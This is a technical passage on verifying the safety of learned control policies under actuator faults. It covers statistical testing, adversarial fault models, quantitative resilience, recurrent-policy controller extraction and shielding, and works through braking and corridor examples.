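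The guarantee also applies only to starting conditions drawn from the sampled distribution, which here is uniform. If a track has 1,000 possible starting cells and two of them lead to a certain crash, a sample of 299 random starts misses both cells 55 percent of the time. The claim that at most 1 percent of runs crash would still be true, since the actual figure is 0.2 percent. But a car that always starts in one of those two cells would crash every time. Testing each starting cell separately would reveal the problem but would take many more simulation runs.

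### One crash in a million

Three million runs without a crash support a claim of at most one crash per million runs. If each run takes 20 decisions and each decision takes 1 millisecond, all three million take about 17 hours on one processor. Supporting a claim of at most one crash per billion runs would take the same processor almost two years. These figures are for a toy model of a car, and a detailed traffic simulator can take seconds or minutes per run.

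The tester must also fix the number of runs in advance. A single crash raises the requirement from 3 million runs to about 4.7 million. If the tester plans 3 million runs but extends the test to 4.7 million whenever one crash occurs, a car with a crash probability of exactly one in a million per run would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

Importance sampling can reduce the computation needed by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting the estimate. For Racetrack, the analyst could simulate 50 percent noise to estimate the crash probability at 20 percent noise. Each failed command multiplies the weight of a run by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each successful one multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A run that crashes after ten failed commands and five successful ones has a weight of 0.0011. The estimate is the total weight of the runs that crash, divided by the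 number of all runs.

But a poor choice of noise can make the estimate worse. Suppose a flaw in the network causes a crash only when 15 commands in a row all work. This happens in 3.5 percent of runs at 20 percent noise, but in only one run out of 32,768 at 50 percent noise. A sample of 10,000 runs at 50 percent noise would include no such crash about 74 percent of the time, and the analyst would see no sign that anything was missing.

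Another technique, multilevel splitting, divides the path to a rare failure into stages. If there are six stages and a run passes each with probability 0.1, the failure probability is one in a million. The analyst can estimate each stage's probability from 10,000 partial runs that start where earlier runs passed the previous stage. In the ideal case, these 60,000 partial runs estimate the failure probability with a typical error of about 7 percent of its true value. Plain simulation would need about 185 million full runs for the same accuracy. The method requires a simulator that can restart from saved states and a good measure of how close a run is to failure. It doesn't help with sudden failures that have no intermediate stages.

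Rare failures raise the same difficulty for a single network decision. *Statistical Verification of Neural Networks* (Webb, 2018) estimates the probability that an input drawn from a given distribution violates a property. This measures how robust a network is even when it has some violations, and the method scales to larger networks than classical verification does. In a driving task, though, the analyst would also need to know how often the car meets those inputs.

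### Opponents and deliberate search

Simulation has a more basic problem with opponents, because something has to choose their moves. Some statistical tools choose at random when the model leaves a decision open. Suppose an opponent has nine possible moves at each of five steps, and exactly one sequence causes a crash. The worst-case crash probability is 1, but an opponent moving at random plays that sequence on average once in 59,049 runs. The chance of seeing it in 18,445 runs is 27 percent. Training an opponent to exploit the agent is more effective, as the poker and Go experiments show.

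Search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) examined 18 papers published since 2018, more than half of them from 2022 or early 2023. One method they describe, Bayesian optimisation, uses a statistical model to predict how close the agent will come to violating a property in each untested environment. It then tests the environment where the agent is predicted to come closest, and uses the result to update the other predictions.

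A genetic algorithm runs the agent on a population of test cases and scores each result, for example by how close the car came to a wall. It keeps the most promising cases, combines and alters them to create new ones, and repeats this until the testing budget runs out. On Racetrack, a case could consist of a starting cell and a list of the steps at which the acceleration fails.

A failure found this way proves that the agent can fail, but the share of failing tests isn't a failure probability, because the search is designed to favour difficult cases. Finding no failure proves nothing about the cases it skipped. The engineer can still estimate the crash probability from a dangerous start by simulating the car from there with fresh random noise. With 18,445 runs, the estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, and the crash probability from the worst start is at least as high as that true value.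 Fresh runs matter because the highest of 1,000 noisy estimates is likely to be too high partly by chance.

Failures can also be used to retrain the agent. When the framework by Tappler, Pferscher and co-authors (2024) detects unsafe behaviour, it uses fuzz testing, which tries many varied action sequences, to find safe ways through the same situation. The agent then learns from these demonstrations. In their experiments, this produced safe, high-performing policies without expert knowledge. After retraining, an engineer must estimate the crash probability again from new runs, because the old runs came from a different Markov chain.

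## Braking with a failing actuator: safety margin and deadline

In Racetrack, a failed command does not make the next one more likely to fail, but once a brake has lost its hydraulic fluid, every later command fails too. A small example shows how such a lasting failure affects the choice of a safety margin.

A vehicle moves one cell per step until a brake command stops it. Each command fails independently with probability 0.2, and the agent starts braking m cells before a wall. The vehicle hits the wall only if the first m commands all fail, so the collision probability is 0.2ᵐ. A limit of 1 percent therefore requires a margin of three cells. The vehicle stops within the first two commands with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

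If there is also a 1 percent chance that the brake has already failed when the agent needs it, the collision probability becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2ᵐ, because a failed brake causes a collision whatever the margin.

| Margin in cells | Independent faults only | With a 1 percent chance of a dead brake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.0080 | 0.0179 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.0116 |
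| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.0103 |

None of the margins lowers the last column to 1 percent. An engineer who recorded only how often a first command fails would hardly notice the problem, because that rate rises just from 20 to 20.8 percent.

The vehicle must pass both a collision test and a deadline test. Suppose the probability of a collision must be at most 0.01, and the probability of a safe stop within two steps must be at least 0.95. With independent faults and a margin of three cells, the vehicle passes both tests. When the brake may be dead, the vehicle still passes the deadline test, because it stops safely within two steps with probability 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.9504, but it fails the collision test, so someone who measured only stopping times would approve it.

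To include the dead brake, the model's state has to record whether the brake still works. The agent can't observe this, but it can estimate the probability from its failed commands. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the brake is dead is 5 percent after one failure, 20 percent after two and 56 percent after three. The estimate is useful only if the agent has another way to stop.

A second brake that has the same faults but fails independently of the first would solve the problem. If the agent commands both brakes at every step, a margin of two cells gives a collision probability of 0.25 percent. But if both brakes depend on one fluid line, they can go dead together, and the collision probability again can't fall below 1 percent. Testing the brake before each journey also helps. If the test catches nine out of ten dead brakes and those vehicles are kept off the road, a margin of three cells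 gives a collision probability of 0.9 percent.

### A fault at the worst moment

The 1 percent figure has to come from records of similar brakes. Where there are no records, or where an attacker might cause the fault, the analyst can assume that the fault happens at the worst possible time. Mguni (2019), in *Cutting Your Losses*, treats this as a game between a controller and an adversary who chooses only when the fault happens. In Mguni's example of actuator failure, the agent keeps only some of its actuators after the fault and has to perform as well as it can with those.

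Suppose a delivery vehicle earns 10 points if it takes a mountain road and 6 if it takes a flat one. If its brakes weaken on the mountain descent, it crashes and loses 100 points. If they weaken anywhere else, it can still use the flat road and earn 4. With a 1 percent chance of failure on the descent, the mountain road is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 points, so an agent that maximises its average reward takes it. Against an adversary that chooses when the brakes weaken, the mountain road is worth −100 and the flat road 4. The adversary would wait for the descent, because weakening the brakes earlier would leave the vehicle with 4 points.

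Mguni's equation expresses the same reasoning for every state. Let G(s) be the value of continuing from state s with only the remaining actuators, R(s, a) the immediate reward and γ a discount factor below 1. The value of the game is then

J(s) = min{ G(s), maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · J(s′)] },

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The adversary strikes as soon as G(s) is no higher than the value of playing on. Mguni proves that the game has a well-defined value and that applying the equation repeatedly converges to it. The paper also gives an algorithm that approximates this value from simulated runs, for use when nobody knows the transition probabilities.

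These results concern discounted reward, not the probability of a crash. With γ = 0.99, a crash 100 steps ahead counts for only 37 percent of its full penalty. In the game, the agent can switch to its reduced set of actions as soon as the fault occurs, whereas a real vehicle needs time to detect the fault.

To verify a policy that has already been trained, an analyst can put the adversary's choice into the recursion for F(s, k). Let F₁ be the failure probability after the fault and F₀ the worst-case failure probability before it. At each state that isn't yet a failure, with at least one step left,

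F₀(s, k) = max{ F₁(s, k), Σ P(s, s′) · F₀(s′, k − 1) }.

The first option is to strike now, and the second is to wait for one step.

Suppose the vehicle has a backup brake that takes over when the main brake fails, and each backup command works with probability 0.5. The adversary does the most damage by disabling the main brake as braking begins, which makes the collision probability 0.5ᵐ for a margin of m cells. Keeping that probability within 1 percent now requires a margin of seven cells instead of three, and a 95 percent chance of stopping requires five steps instead of two. Because the check assumes the main brake fails at the worst moment, making that brake more reliable wouldn't change either number or help the vehicle pass.

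### Wrong commands at random times

An actuator may also do something harmful in place of the command. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, combine chance with a worst case to model this. At each step, the agent's action takes effect with probability 1 − α, and an adversary's action replaces it with probability α. If the two policies are π and π̄, the probability that action a takes effect in state s is

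(1 − α) · π(a|s) + α · π̄(a|s).

In the braking example, let α = 0.2 and suppose the worst replacement for a brake command is to accelerate, which moves the vehicle two cells. With a margin of three cells, two replaced commands are enough for a collision, so the collision probability is 0.04 instead of 0.008. A margin of five cells reduces the probability to 0.008 again. The adversary still depends on an independent random draw at every step, as do the sticky commands in MOSAIC, so this model can't represent a brake that fails permanently.

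Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent always has a deterministic optimal policy. Only one of the two actions takes effect at each step, so the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable. In their second model, however, the adversary disturbs every action, and the executed action is (1 − α) times the agent's plus α times the adversary's. The two choices interact, and for some problems every optimal policy is random. A policy trained for that model may therefore need the methods described earlier for verifying random policies.

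The proofs assume exact computation. For larger problems, Tessler and colleagues trained neural networks to play the agent and the adversary. They call this version a heuristic because training is not guaranteed to converge. They chose the settings, including α = 0.1, on a simulated one-legged robot and then used them on other simulated robots. In most tasks, these agents did better than ordinarily trained ones when the robot's mass changed or random actions replaced some commands. They often did better even without any disturbance.

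One exception was pole balancing, where training with the action-replacing adversary gave worse results than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn the task, or that settings chosen for one robot may not have suited another.

The tests chose replacement actions at random rather than choosing the worst ones, so they measure average performance. To bound the failure probability, an analyst would have to compute F(s, k) with the most damaging replacement in every state. This is feasible for a small finite model, but a walking robot would need an abstraction with many more variables than the two or four in Bacci and Parker's balancing tasks.

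### How much time a hostile actuator costs

The International Space Station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes after thrusters on its Nauka module malfunctioned. Bouvier and Ornik (2022) use this incident to introduce their study of actuators that work against the controller, *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*. They call a system resilient if it can still reach every target, whatever the faulty actuators do. Because a task may have a time limit, they also ask how much longer the system takes to reach a target.

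The measure comes from *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier, Xu and Ornik, 2021). Earlier research on actuator failure mostly covered actuators that lock in place or weaken. In this paper, the faulty actuator can push as hard as a healthy one, and the controller can measure its output but not change it.

Let T_N be the shortest time in which the healthy system can reach a target, and let T_M be the shortest time after the malfunction, when the faulty actuator behaves in whatever way causes the longest delay. Quantitative resilience is the smallest value of T_N/T_M over all targets. A value of 1 means that the fault causes no delay, and 0.5 means that some target can take twice as long to reach.

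Suppose three equal actuators move an object along a line, and each can add any speed between −1 and 1. Together they can move it at a speed of 3. If an adversary controls one and pushes backwards at full strength, the speed falls to 2 − 1 = 1, so the object takes three times as long and the quantitative resilience is 1/3. If that actuator had just stopped working, the speed would be 2 and the object would take only 50 percent longer. With two actuators, the adversary can use one to cancel the other, and the object may never arrive.

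With n equal actuators, one of them hostile, the object takes n/(n − 2) times as long to stop as it would if all n worked. To keep the delay within 50 percent, an engineer therefore needs at least six actuators.

The penalty is smaller if the actuators set acceleration instead of speed. The distance covered from rest grows with the square of the time, so with a third of the acceleration the journey takes only √3 (about 1.7) times as long. Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021), in *Quantitative Resilience of Generalized Integrators*, prove the general form of this result. They also reduce the calculation for one faulty actuator from four nested optimisation problems to a linear one.

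One example is a drone with eight propellers, four of which push sideways. After losing any one propeller, the drone may take ten times as long to reach a given rate of rotation and about three times as long to reach a given orientation. If it loses a sideways propeller, it can't always reach a chosen position, because only the opposite propeller can counteract the lost one.

Their spacecraft example has figures that contradict each other. For the thrust components the spacecraft can survive losing, they give a maximum slowdown of 6.8 times over all targets. But they also report that losing some of these same components multiplies the time for one particular manoeuvre by up to 151.1. The slowdown for one target can't exceed the maximum over all targets, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

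These results concern control systems, not learned policies. T_M assumes that the controller responds as well as possible and correctly predicts the faulty actuator's worst behaviour. Bouvier and colleagues defend this assumption by proving that the worst behaviour is constant for the systems they study. A learned policy may respond much less well, so T_M is a lower limit on its worst-case time. If T_M is longer than the deadline, no training can produce a policy guaranteed to be on time. If T_M is shorter, the policy still needs its own check.

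The theory is also limited to simple kinds of motion. Bouvier and Ornik extend it to linear systems that move by themselves between commands, but obtain only bounds on the two times, not exact values. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* (2022) leaves for future work non-linear systems and the problem of keeping a system away from dangerous places while it completes its task. The vehicle approaching a wall would need that protection, because a fast route to its target could still pass through the wall.

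### Learned robots and failures they haven't met

Recent experiments with learned robots measure how often a robot can finish its task after a fault it did not encounter in training. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) studies a seven-joint robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

They leave this model unchanged and train a small network to correct its commands. The correction is limited to a tenth of the largest permitted command in each direction. The network uses the last 16 commands and responses to estimate how much each joint still moves when commanded. It applies the same learned calculation to every joint, so it can detect a stalled joint even if that joint never failed in training.

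The researchers screened 40 simulated household tasks and kept 28. In each, the unaided model succeeded at least 80 percent of the time with a healthy arm, and at least one training fault left some chance of success and room for improvement. They trained the network with locks on four joints and tested it with a lock on another joint, which they had left out of all fault training. The table gives success rates averaged over the 28 tasks, with 300 test episodes per task and condition in each of three training runs.

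| Controller | Healthy arm | Lock on a training joint | Lock on the excluded joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 91.4% | 41.6% | 24.8% |
| Formula that shifts motion to responsive joints | 81.6% | 61.3% | 32.9% |
| Equally large network that reads all joints together | 88.1% | 73.8% | 41.9% |
| CAPABLE | 90.8% | 86.7% | 59.3% |
| Planner told the fault and the goal | 89.7% | 70.1% | 62.8% |

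Khoshnazar and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight tasks, excluding each of six joints in turn, to check that the result did not depend on the choice of joint. CAPABLE beat the equally large network every time, with success rates ranging from 48.2 to 88.1 percent.

They also tested five types of fault that were absent from training. CAPABLE did better than the other network when damping or friction increased and when a lock began partway through a task. It did worse when the joint carried out only part of each command, succeeding 62.3 percent of the time against 64.1 percent, and when the joint had a restricted range, 48.2 percent against 54.7. According to the researchers, this is because these two faults look less like the locks used in training, where a commanded joint barely moves.

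On a real arm with software holding one joint still, CAPABLE completed 24 of 30 trials and the other network completed 13. With the excluded joint locked, CAPABLE completed 7 of 10. An exact 95 percent confidence interval for that success rate is 35 to 93 percent, which is far too wide to support a safety claim.

Even a precise success rate would not show whether an arm that failed its task had halted harmlessly or thrown a plate. Khoshnazar and colleagues point out that operators usually halt a robot once they detect a fault, which is safe but can be costly. A policy that always halted would score zero in their table, although it might be the only one that satisfied a strict limit on collisions. An average can also hide poor performance on one group of tasks. With the excluded joint locked, CAPABLE's success rate was 73.3 percent in one of the benchmark's four task groups and 45.2 percent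 in another.

In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) use no faults in training. Their controller compares the robot's joint movements with a recording of healthy movement and learns a correction while the robot runs. The correction has a fixed maximum size and gains influence only after the robot's reward has stayed low for some time. For the actuator fault, they weakened all the motors of a simulated robot by the same factor, which is a different problem from a single motor failing.

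Over 30 runs per condition with weakened motors, the correction raised the mean return, the total reward in an episode, from 3,612 to 7,239 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and from 8,168 to 13,981 on a simulated humanoid. These are gains of 100 and 71 percent, although the paper's abstract gives maximum gains of 66 and 53 percent under moderate faults.

The spread between runs matters as much as the mean. On HalfCheetah, a competing controller trained with faults had a mean return of 7,548 with a standard deviation of 250. The new controller's mean was almost as high, but its standard deviation was 2,159, so some of its runs must have gone much worse than average. On the humanoid, the standard deviation was 5,624. We can't tell from the mean how many of the 30 humanoids fell. Even if none had, 30 runs would only be enough to claim that at most about 10 percent of runs end in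 a fall.

Jayasinghe and colleagues state that they give no formal guarantee of stability. The correction is limited in size, but even a small command at the wrong time can topple a robot. The correction could also come too late, because a robot that loses its balance quickly may fall before its average reward has dropped far enough for the correction to take effect.

### How long the vehicle has to react

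ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, treats this delay as a deadline. Its fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. Within that interval, the vehicle has to detect the fault and either reach a safe state or enter an emergency mode that keeps it safe until it reaches one.

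In the braking example, suppose the main brake has already failed when the agent starts braking four cells before the wall. Without a safety mechanism, the vehicle hits the wall after four steps, so the interval is four steps long. Suppose the vehicle also has a backup brake that always works on the first command. If the agent switches to it after three failed commands, the vehicle stops one cell before the wall, but after a fourth failure the vehicle would already have hit the wall.

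Switching earlier needs less room but causes more false alarms. The table again assumes a 1 percent chance of a dead brake and a 20 percent chance that a working brake misses a command.

| Failed commands before switching | Smallest safe margin | Approaches that use the backup | Share of these with a dead main brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cells | 20.8% | 5% |
| 2 | 3 cells | 5.0% | 20% |
| 3 | 4 cells | 1.8% | 56% |

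If the backup brake is dead 1 percent of the time, independently of the main one, switching after three failures with a margin of four cells gives a collision probability of about 0.018 percent. Without the backup, the same margin gives 1.16 percent, which is above the limit.

For a real car, the time available to respond to a brake failure depends on speed and distance. Suppose the main brake fails 60 metres before an obstacle and the backup can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, braking takes 25 metres, which leaves 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds, to detect the fault and engage the backup. At 30 metres per second, braking takes about 56 metres and leaves only 0.125 seconds.

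A learned fault detector's response time varies, so the check has to bound the probability of a late response. It also has to cover the fastest approach and shortest distance the policy allows. If the detector can't be made faster, the agent can slow down earlier, which gives it more time to detect a fault but makes it arrive later.

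## Recurrent policies that see only part of the state

The braking agent can't observe whether its brake is dead, so it has to count its failed commands. For tasks that need memory like this, many learned agents use a recurrent neural network. The network keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it after every observation. The hidden state can take infinitely many values, so a program can't list every combination of hidden state and world state.

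Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, replace the recurrent network's hidden state with a finite number of memory values to get a finite-state controller, which a model checker can analyse exactly. If the controller fails the check, their method uses the details of the failure to improve it.

### A corridor agent that counts

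A finite-state controller has two rules. When its memory value is n and it observes z, it picks action a with probability α(a|n, z). It then changes its memory value to n′ with probability δ(n′|n, z, a). Together, the controller and the world form a Markov chain whose states are pairs of a world state s and a memory value n. If s produces the observation z, the chain moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability

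P((s, n), (s′, n′)) = Σₐ α(a|n, z) · T(s, a, s′) · δ(n′|n, z, a).

In the three-cell corridor, the agent has to go right, left, right but can't tell the cells apart. A controller with three memory values can count its commands. It chooses right at count 1, left at count 2 and right at count 3, and then starts again at 1. It reaches the goal in three steps with certainty.

Now suppose that each command is lost with probability 0.2 and the agent doesn't notice. From cell 1 and count 1, the chain moves to cell 2 and count 2 with probability 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. With probability 0.2 it stays in cell 1 but the count still rises to 2, so the count no longer matches the position. The controller then plays left in cell 1, which does nothing.

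The controller arrives within three steps only if all three commands work, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512. For the memoryless policy that goes right with probability 0.6, lost commands reduce the probability of arriving within three steps from 0.144 to 0.074. The last column of the table is for an agent with a sensor that detects lost commands, so the agent counts only the commands that worked.

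| Deadline in steps | Memoryless policy | Counts all commands | Counts only commands that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 0.614 | 0.819 |
| 6 | 0.273 | 0.729 | 0.983 |
| 12 | 0.561 | 0.869 | over 0.9999 |

If the agent that counts all commands hasn't arrived after three steps, it is in cell 1 with probability 0.34, cell 2 with probability 0.39 and cell 3 with probability 0.26, so its position is hard to infer from its count. The sensor can't help the agent meet the three-step deadline, which leaves no time to repeat a command, but it helps a lot with later deadlines.

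### From network to controller

In the journal version, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe the procedure in more detail:

1. **Training.** The program computes a good policy for an agent that sees the full state and simulates it. It records the actions along with what an agent with a limited view would have observed. The recurrent network learns to predict the actions from these observations.
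2. **Extraction.** The program inserts a small extra network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This allows at most 3ᴮ memory values. The program runs the modified network many times and records which memory values occur and how they follow one another.
3. **Checking.** It builds the chain of pairs, and PRISM or Storm computes the probability that the requirement holds.
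4. **Diagnosis.** If the probability is too low, the program collects the critical pairs, meaning those from which success is too unlikely. It then decides whether the network needs more training or the controller needs more memory.

To decide whether to generate more training data or allow more memory values, the program measures the entropy of the controller's action choices in the critical pairs. The entropy is scaled to be 0 if the controller always picks the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. If the average is above a threshold such as 0.5, the program treats the network's choices as guesses and generates more training data from the critical states. If the average is lower, the controller favors certain actions but they are wrong, perhaps because one memory value covers situations that need different actions, so the program allows more memory values. The outline in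 the 2020 paper reverses this rule, but the detailed descriptions in both papers match the version given here.

In a small example, an agent starts in one of three positions that look the same and has to reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A controller that has one memory value and always moves up succeeds from only one of the three positions, so it reaches the target with probability 1/3. Its entropy is 0, so the program adds a second memory value. The new controller can alternate between up and down, and it meets the requirement.

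The training data come from an agent that sees more of the state than the network does, which can cause problems. In the corridor with lost commands, an agent that sees its cell repeats a lost command, so its second command is left 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent. A network that learned these proportions exactly would play left with probability 0.8 whether or not the first command had worked. It would arrive within three steps with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328, well below the simple counter's 0.512.

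### How well the controllers did

In the Navigation task, an agent with a limited view must reach a target without hitting fixed obstacles or a randomly moving one. In Slippery, the agent must keep travelling between two places without hitting an obstacle, and it sometimes slides sideways. The table gives the probability of success for two kinds of controller and for PRISM-POMDP, a solver that searches for a near-optimal policy. The hand-designed memory comes from an earlier version of the method, *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019).

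| Task | PRISM-POMDP | Best hand-designed memory | Extracted controller | Time for extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 0.93 (a bound) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 3 minutes |
| Navigation, 5 × 5 | out of memory | 0.92 | 0.95 | 5 minutes |
| Navigation, 10 × 10 | out of memory | 0.83 | 0.85 | 43 minutes |
| Navigation, 20 × 20 | out of memory | 0.96 | 0.98 | 2.3 hours |
| Navigation, 30 × 30 | out of memory | 0.95 | 0.97 | 17 hours |
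| Slippery, 4 × 4 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 3 minutes |
| Slippery, 5 × 5 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 4 minutes |

The model for the 30 × 30 grid has about 4 million states. For the two largest grids, the researchers trained the network on data from a 10 × 10 grid. This works because the policy depends only on what the agent sees nearby. On the 5 × 5 Navigation grid, training took about two thirds of the 312 seconds, and model checking took only 2 seconds.

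The controllers are small. The Navigation controllers in the 2020 paper have eight or nine memory values, and in the journal version, going beyond about six to eight brings little benefit in most tasks. For the 10 × 10 grid, the 2020 paper reports a success probability of 0.90 instead of 0.85. The extraction involves chance, so each figure may be correct for the controller it describes.

Not every extracted policy is within 2 percent of the optimum, although Carr and colleagues describe them that way. On the 4 × 4 Slippery grid, the extracted policy reached 0.80, 11 percent below the solver's 0.90. Building the requirement into the training model raised the result to 0.85 but took some extra time. On the large grids no solver finished, so the distance from the optimum is unknown.

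Memory also affects how long an agent takes. In another task, the agent starts at a random place on a 25 × 25 grid and can observe only whether it has reached the goal. The extracted controller needs 35 steps on average, while the hand-designed one needs 531. The 2020 paper lists 16 memory values for the extracted controller and 24 for the hand-designed one, so the number of values alone doesn't explain the difference.

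The method did worse in RockSample, where a rover earns rewards for drilling good rocks and can use a sensor to check a rock first. In the largest version, the extracted controller earned 19.5 points and a conventional solver earned at least 21.5. In a smaller version, the scores were 15.0 and 19.2. A network trained to imitate a fully informed agent may never learn to look for information, because that agent never needs to. In RockSample, the training data contained no sensor checks until the researchers forced some.

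### The controller and the network

The model checker's result applies to the extracted controller. Carr and colleagues state that the guarantee does not directly carry over to the network, because the controller only approximates the network. The simplest solution is to run the controller instead.

An engineer who wants to run the network has to show that the two agree. Suppose that after any possible history, the two can be made to choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. The bound from the check on the most likely action, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, then also limits the difference between their probabilities of success within k steps. For ε = 0.01 and k = 20, the bound is about 18 percentage points. Even this approximate agreement is hard to prove, because it has to hold for histories that never occurred in the recorded runs.

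*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with the controllers extracted from them. Its tool, Lexpop, trains a network by reinforcement learning, without a fully informed agent to imitate. A second network then learns to copy the first using a fixed number of memory values, which the engineer chooses directly. The earlier method instead has 3ᴮ possible values, or 6,561 for B = 8.

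The table shows the probability of success for the first three tasks and a reward for the last two, where higher is better. SAYNT is a leading solver that also produces verified controllers. The extracted controllers have three memory values on average.

| Task | World states | SAYNT, verified | Network, simulated | Extracted controller, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
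| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Network, larger version | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |

The extracted controllers performed nearly as well as the networks in these tasks, though the network values are only estimates. With 512 simulated runs per network, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in an estimated probability at about 0.06 with 95 percent confidence. The table averages over several trained networks, so its errors should be smaller. SAYNT did better on Rocks, the smallest of these tasks, where it could make good use of the full model. Hudák and colleagues couldn't run the 2021 method, so they could not directly compare the two extraction techniques.

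### Checking a controller and finding the best one

Checking a given controller is fairly easy. The chain has at most one state for each pair of world state and memory value, which for the corridor counter means nine states plus the goal. Solving the linear equations given earlier gives the probability of ever reaching a goal. As *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* points out, this takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

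Finding the best controller is much harder. The corridor agent observes nothing useful on the way, so its plan is a list of commands. With a deadline of four steps, there are 16 lists. If one command in five is lost, the best list is right, left, right, right, which succeeds with probability 0.614. With 40 steps, there are about a trillion lists, though a program could in principle still try them all.

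Without a deadline, the list can be arbitrarily long. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that it is then undecidable whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold, even if the agent observes nothing.

Badings and colleagues write that restricting policies to finite memory makes the problem decidable. This holds only if the memory size is fixed in advance. Even with little memory, searching for a policy can be slow. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) is about whether small-memory policies can bring the probability of reaching a target as close to 1 as desired. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

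The extraction loop of Carr, Jansen and Topcu avoids the hard problem by proposing controllers and checking each one. A controller that passes meets the requirement in the model, but a suitable controller may still exist even if none passes.

### Blocking dangerous actions

An engineer can also leave the learned policy unverified and run it with a shield, a program that blocks dangerous actions. Under partial observability, the shield tracks every state the agent might be in, given its past actions and observations, and blocks any action that would be unsafe in at least one of those states.

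Suppose that going left in cell 3 of the corridor drops the agent into a pit, and commands can still get lost unnoticed. After playing right, the agent is in cell 1 or 2. If it then plays left, it may be in any of the three cells, so the shield has to block left from then on. Playing right after that never rules out cell 3, because the command may be lost.

With this shield, the agent never falls, but it can go left only once after trying to leave cell 1. Its probability of arriving is therefore at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Without the shield, the counting controller eventually arrives with probability 0.968 and falls with probability 0.032. A sensor that reports lost commands would remove this conflict between safety and arrival, because the agent would always know its cell and the shield would block left only in cell 3.

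Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use a stricter shield that allows an action only if some policy can still avoid every bad state and reach the goal with probability 1. No policy can do this in the corridor with the pit and no sensor, so no such shield exists there.

The existence of such a policy is decidable, unlike the threshold problem, though deciding it can take exponential time. The answer depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so the engineer doesn't need to know the fault rate. If the model includes transitions that can't happen, a shield that only avoids bad states becomes stricter but remains safe, while a missing transition can make it unsafe. A shield that must also keep the goal reachable needs a model with exactly the right transitions, because it could otherwise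 rely on one that can't happen to reach the goal.

The researchers tested the shields on six grid tasks with several learning algorithms. With REINFORCE, one of these algorithms, agents without a shield broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes, and agents with a shield never did. The average was 1,867 when the researchers switched the shield off suddenly during training and 27 when they phased it out gradually, with 5 more violations after training. An agent can therefore learn from a shield to avoid most violations, but its safety is no longer guaranteed once the shield is removed.

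Carr and colleagues prove that an agent using their shield eventually reaches the goal if it keeps trying every allowed action, but they give no limit on the number of steps. In one task, the agent has to get past a faster robot to an escape door. An agent moving at random reached the door in only 8 percent of episodes with the shield, and in about 1 percent without it. They mention that an engineer can compute shields for a fixed number of steps, which would also guarantee arrival within that number.

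### When the model itself is uncertain

The probabilities in a POMDP may be estimates. A robust POMDP replaces them with sets of possible values, and a robust controller does as well as possible in the worst case. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) explains that the worst-case result is a lower bound on the controller's real performance. If the corridor agent's commands are lost with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, the counter arrives within three steps with probability at least 0.7³ = 0.343.

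Another approach is to list finitely many possible models and look for one controller that does well in all of them. Suppose no commands get lost, but the agent may be in a second corridor. In cell 1 of that corridor, left leads to cell 2 and right does nothing. In cells 2 and 3, right leads towards the goal and left leads back. To reach the goal, the agent must go right, left, right in the first corridor and left, right, right in the second.

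With a deadline of three steps, any fixed list of commands fails in at least one corridor. An agent that picks one of the two correct lists at random succeeds with probability 0.5 in each corridor, which is the best possible guarantee. With a deadline of four steps, the agent doesn't need randomness, because the list "right, left, right, right" reaches the goal in three steps in the first corridor and in four in the second.

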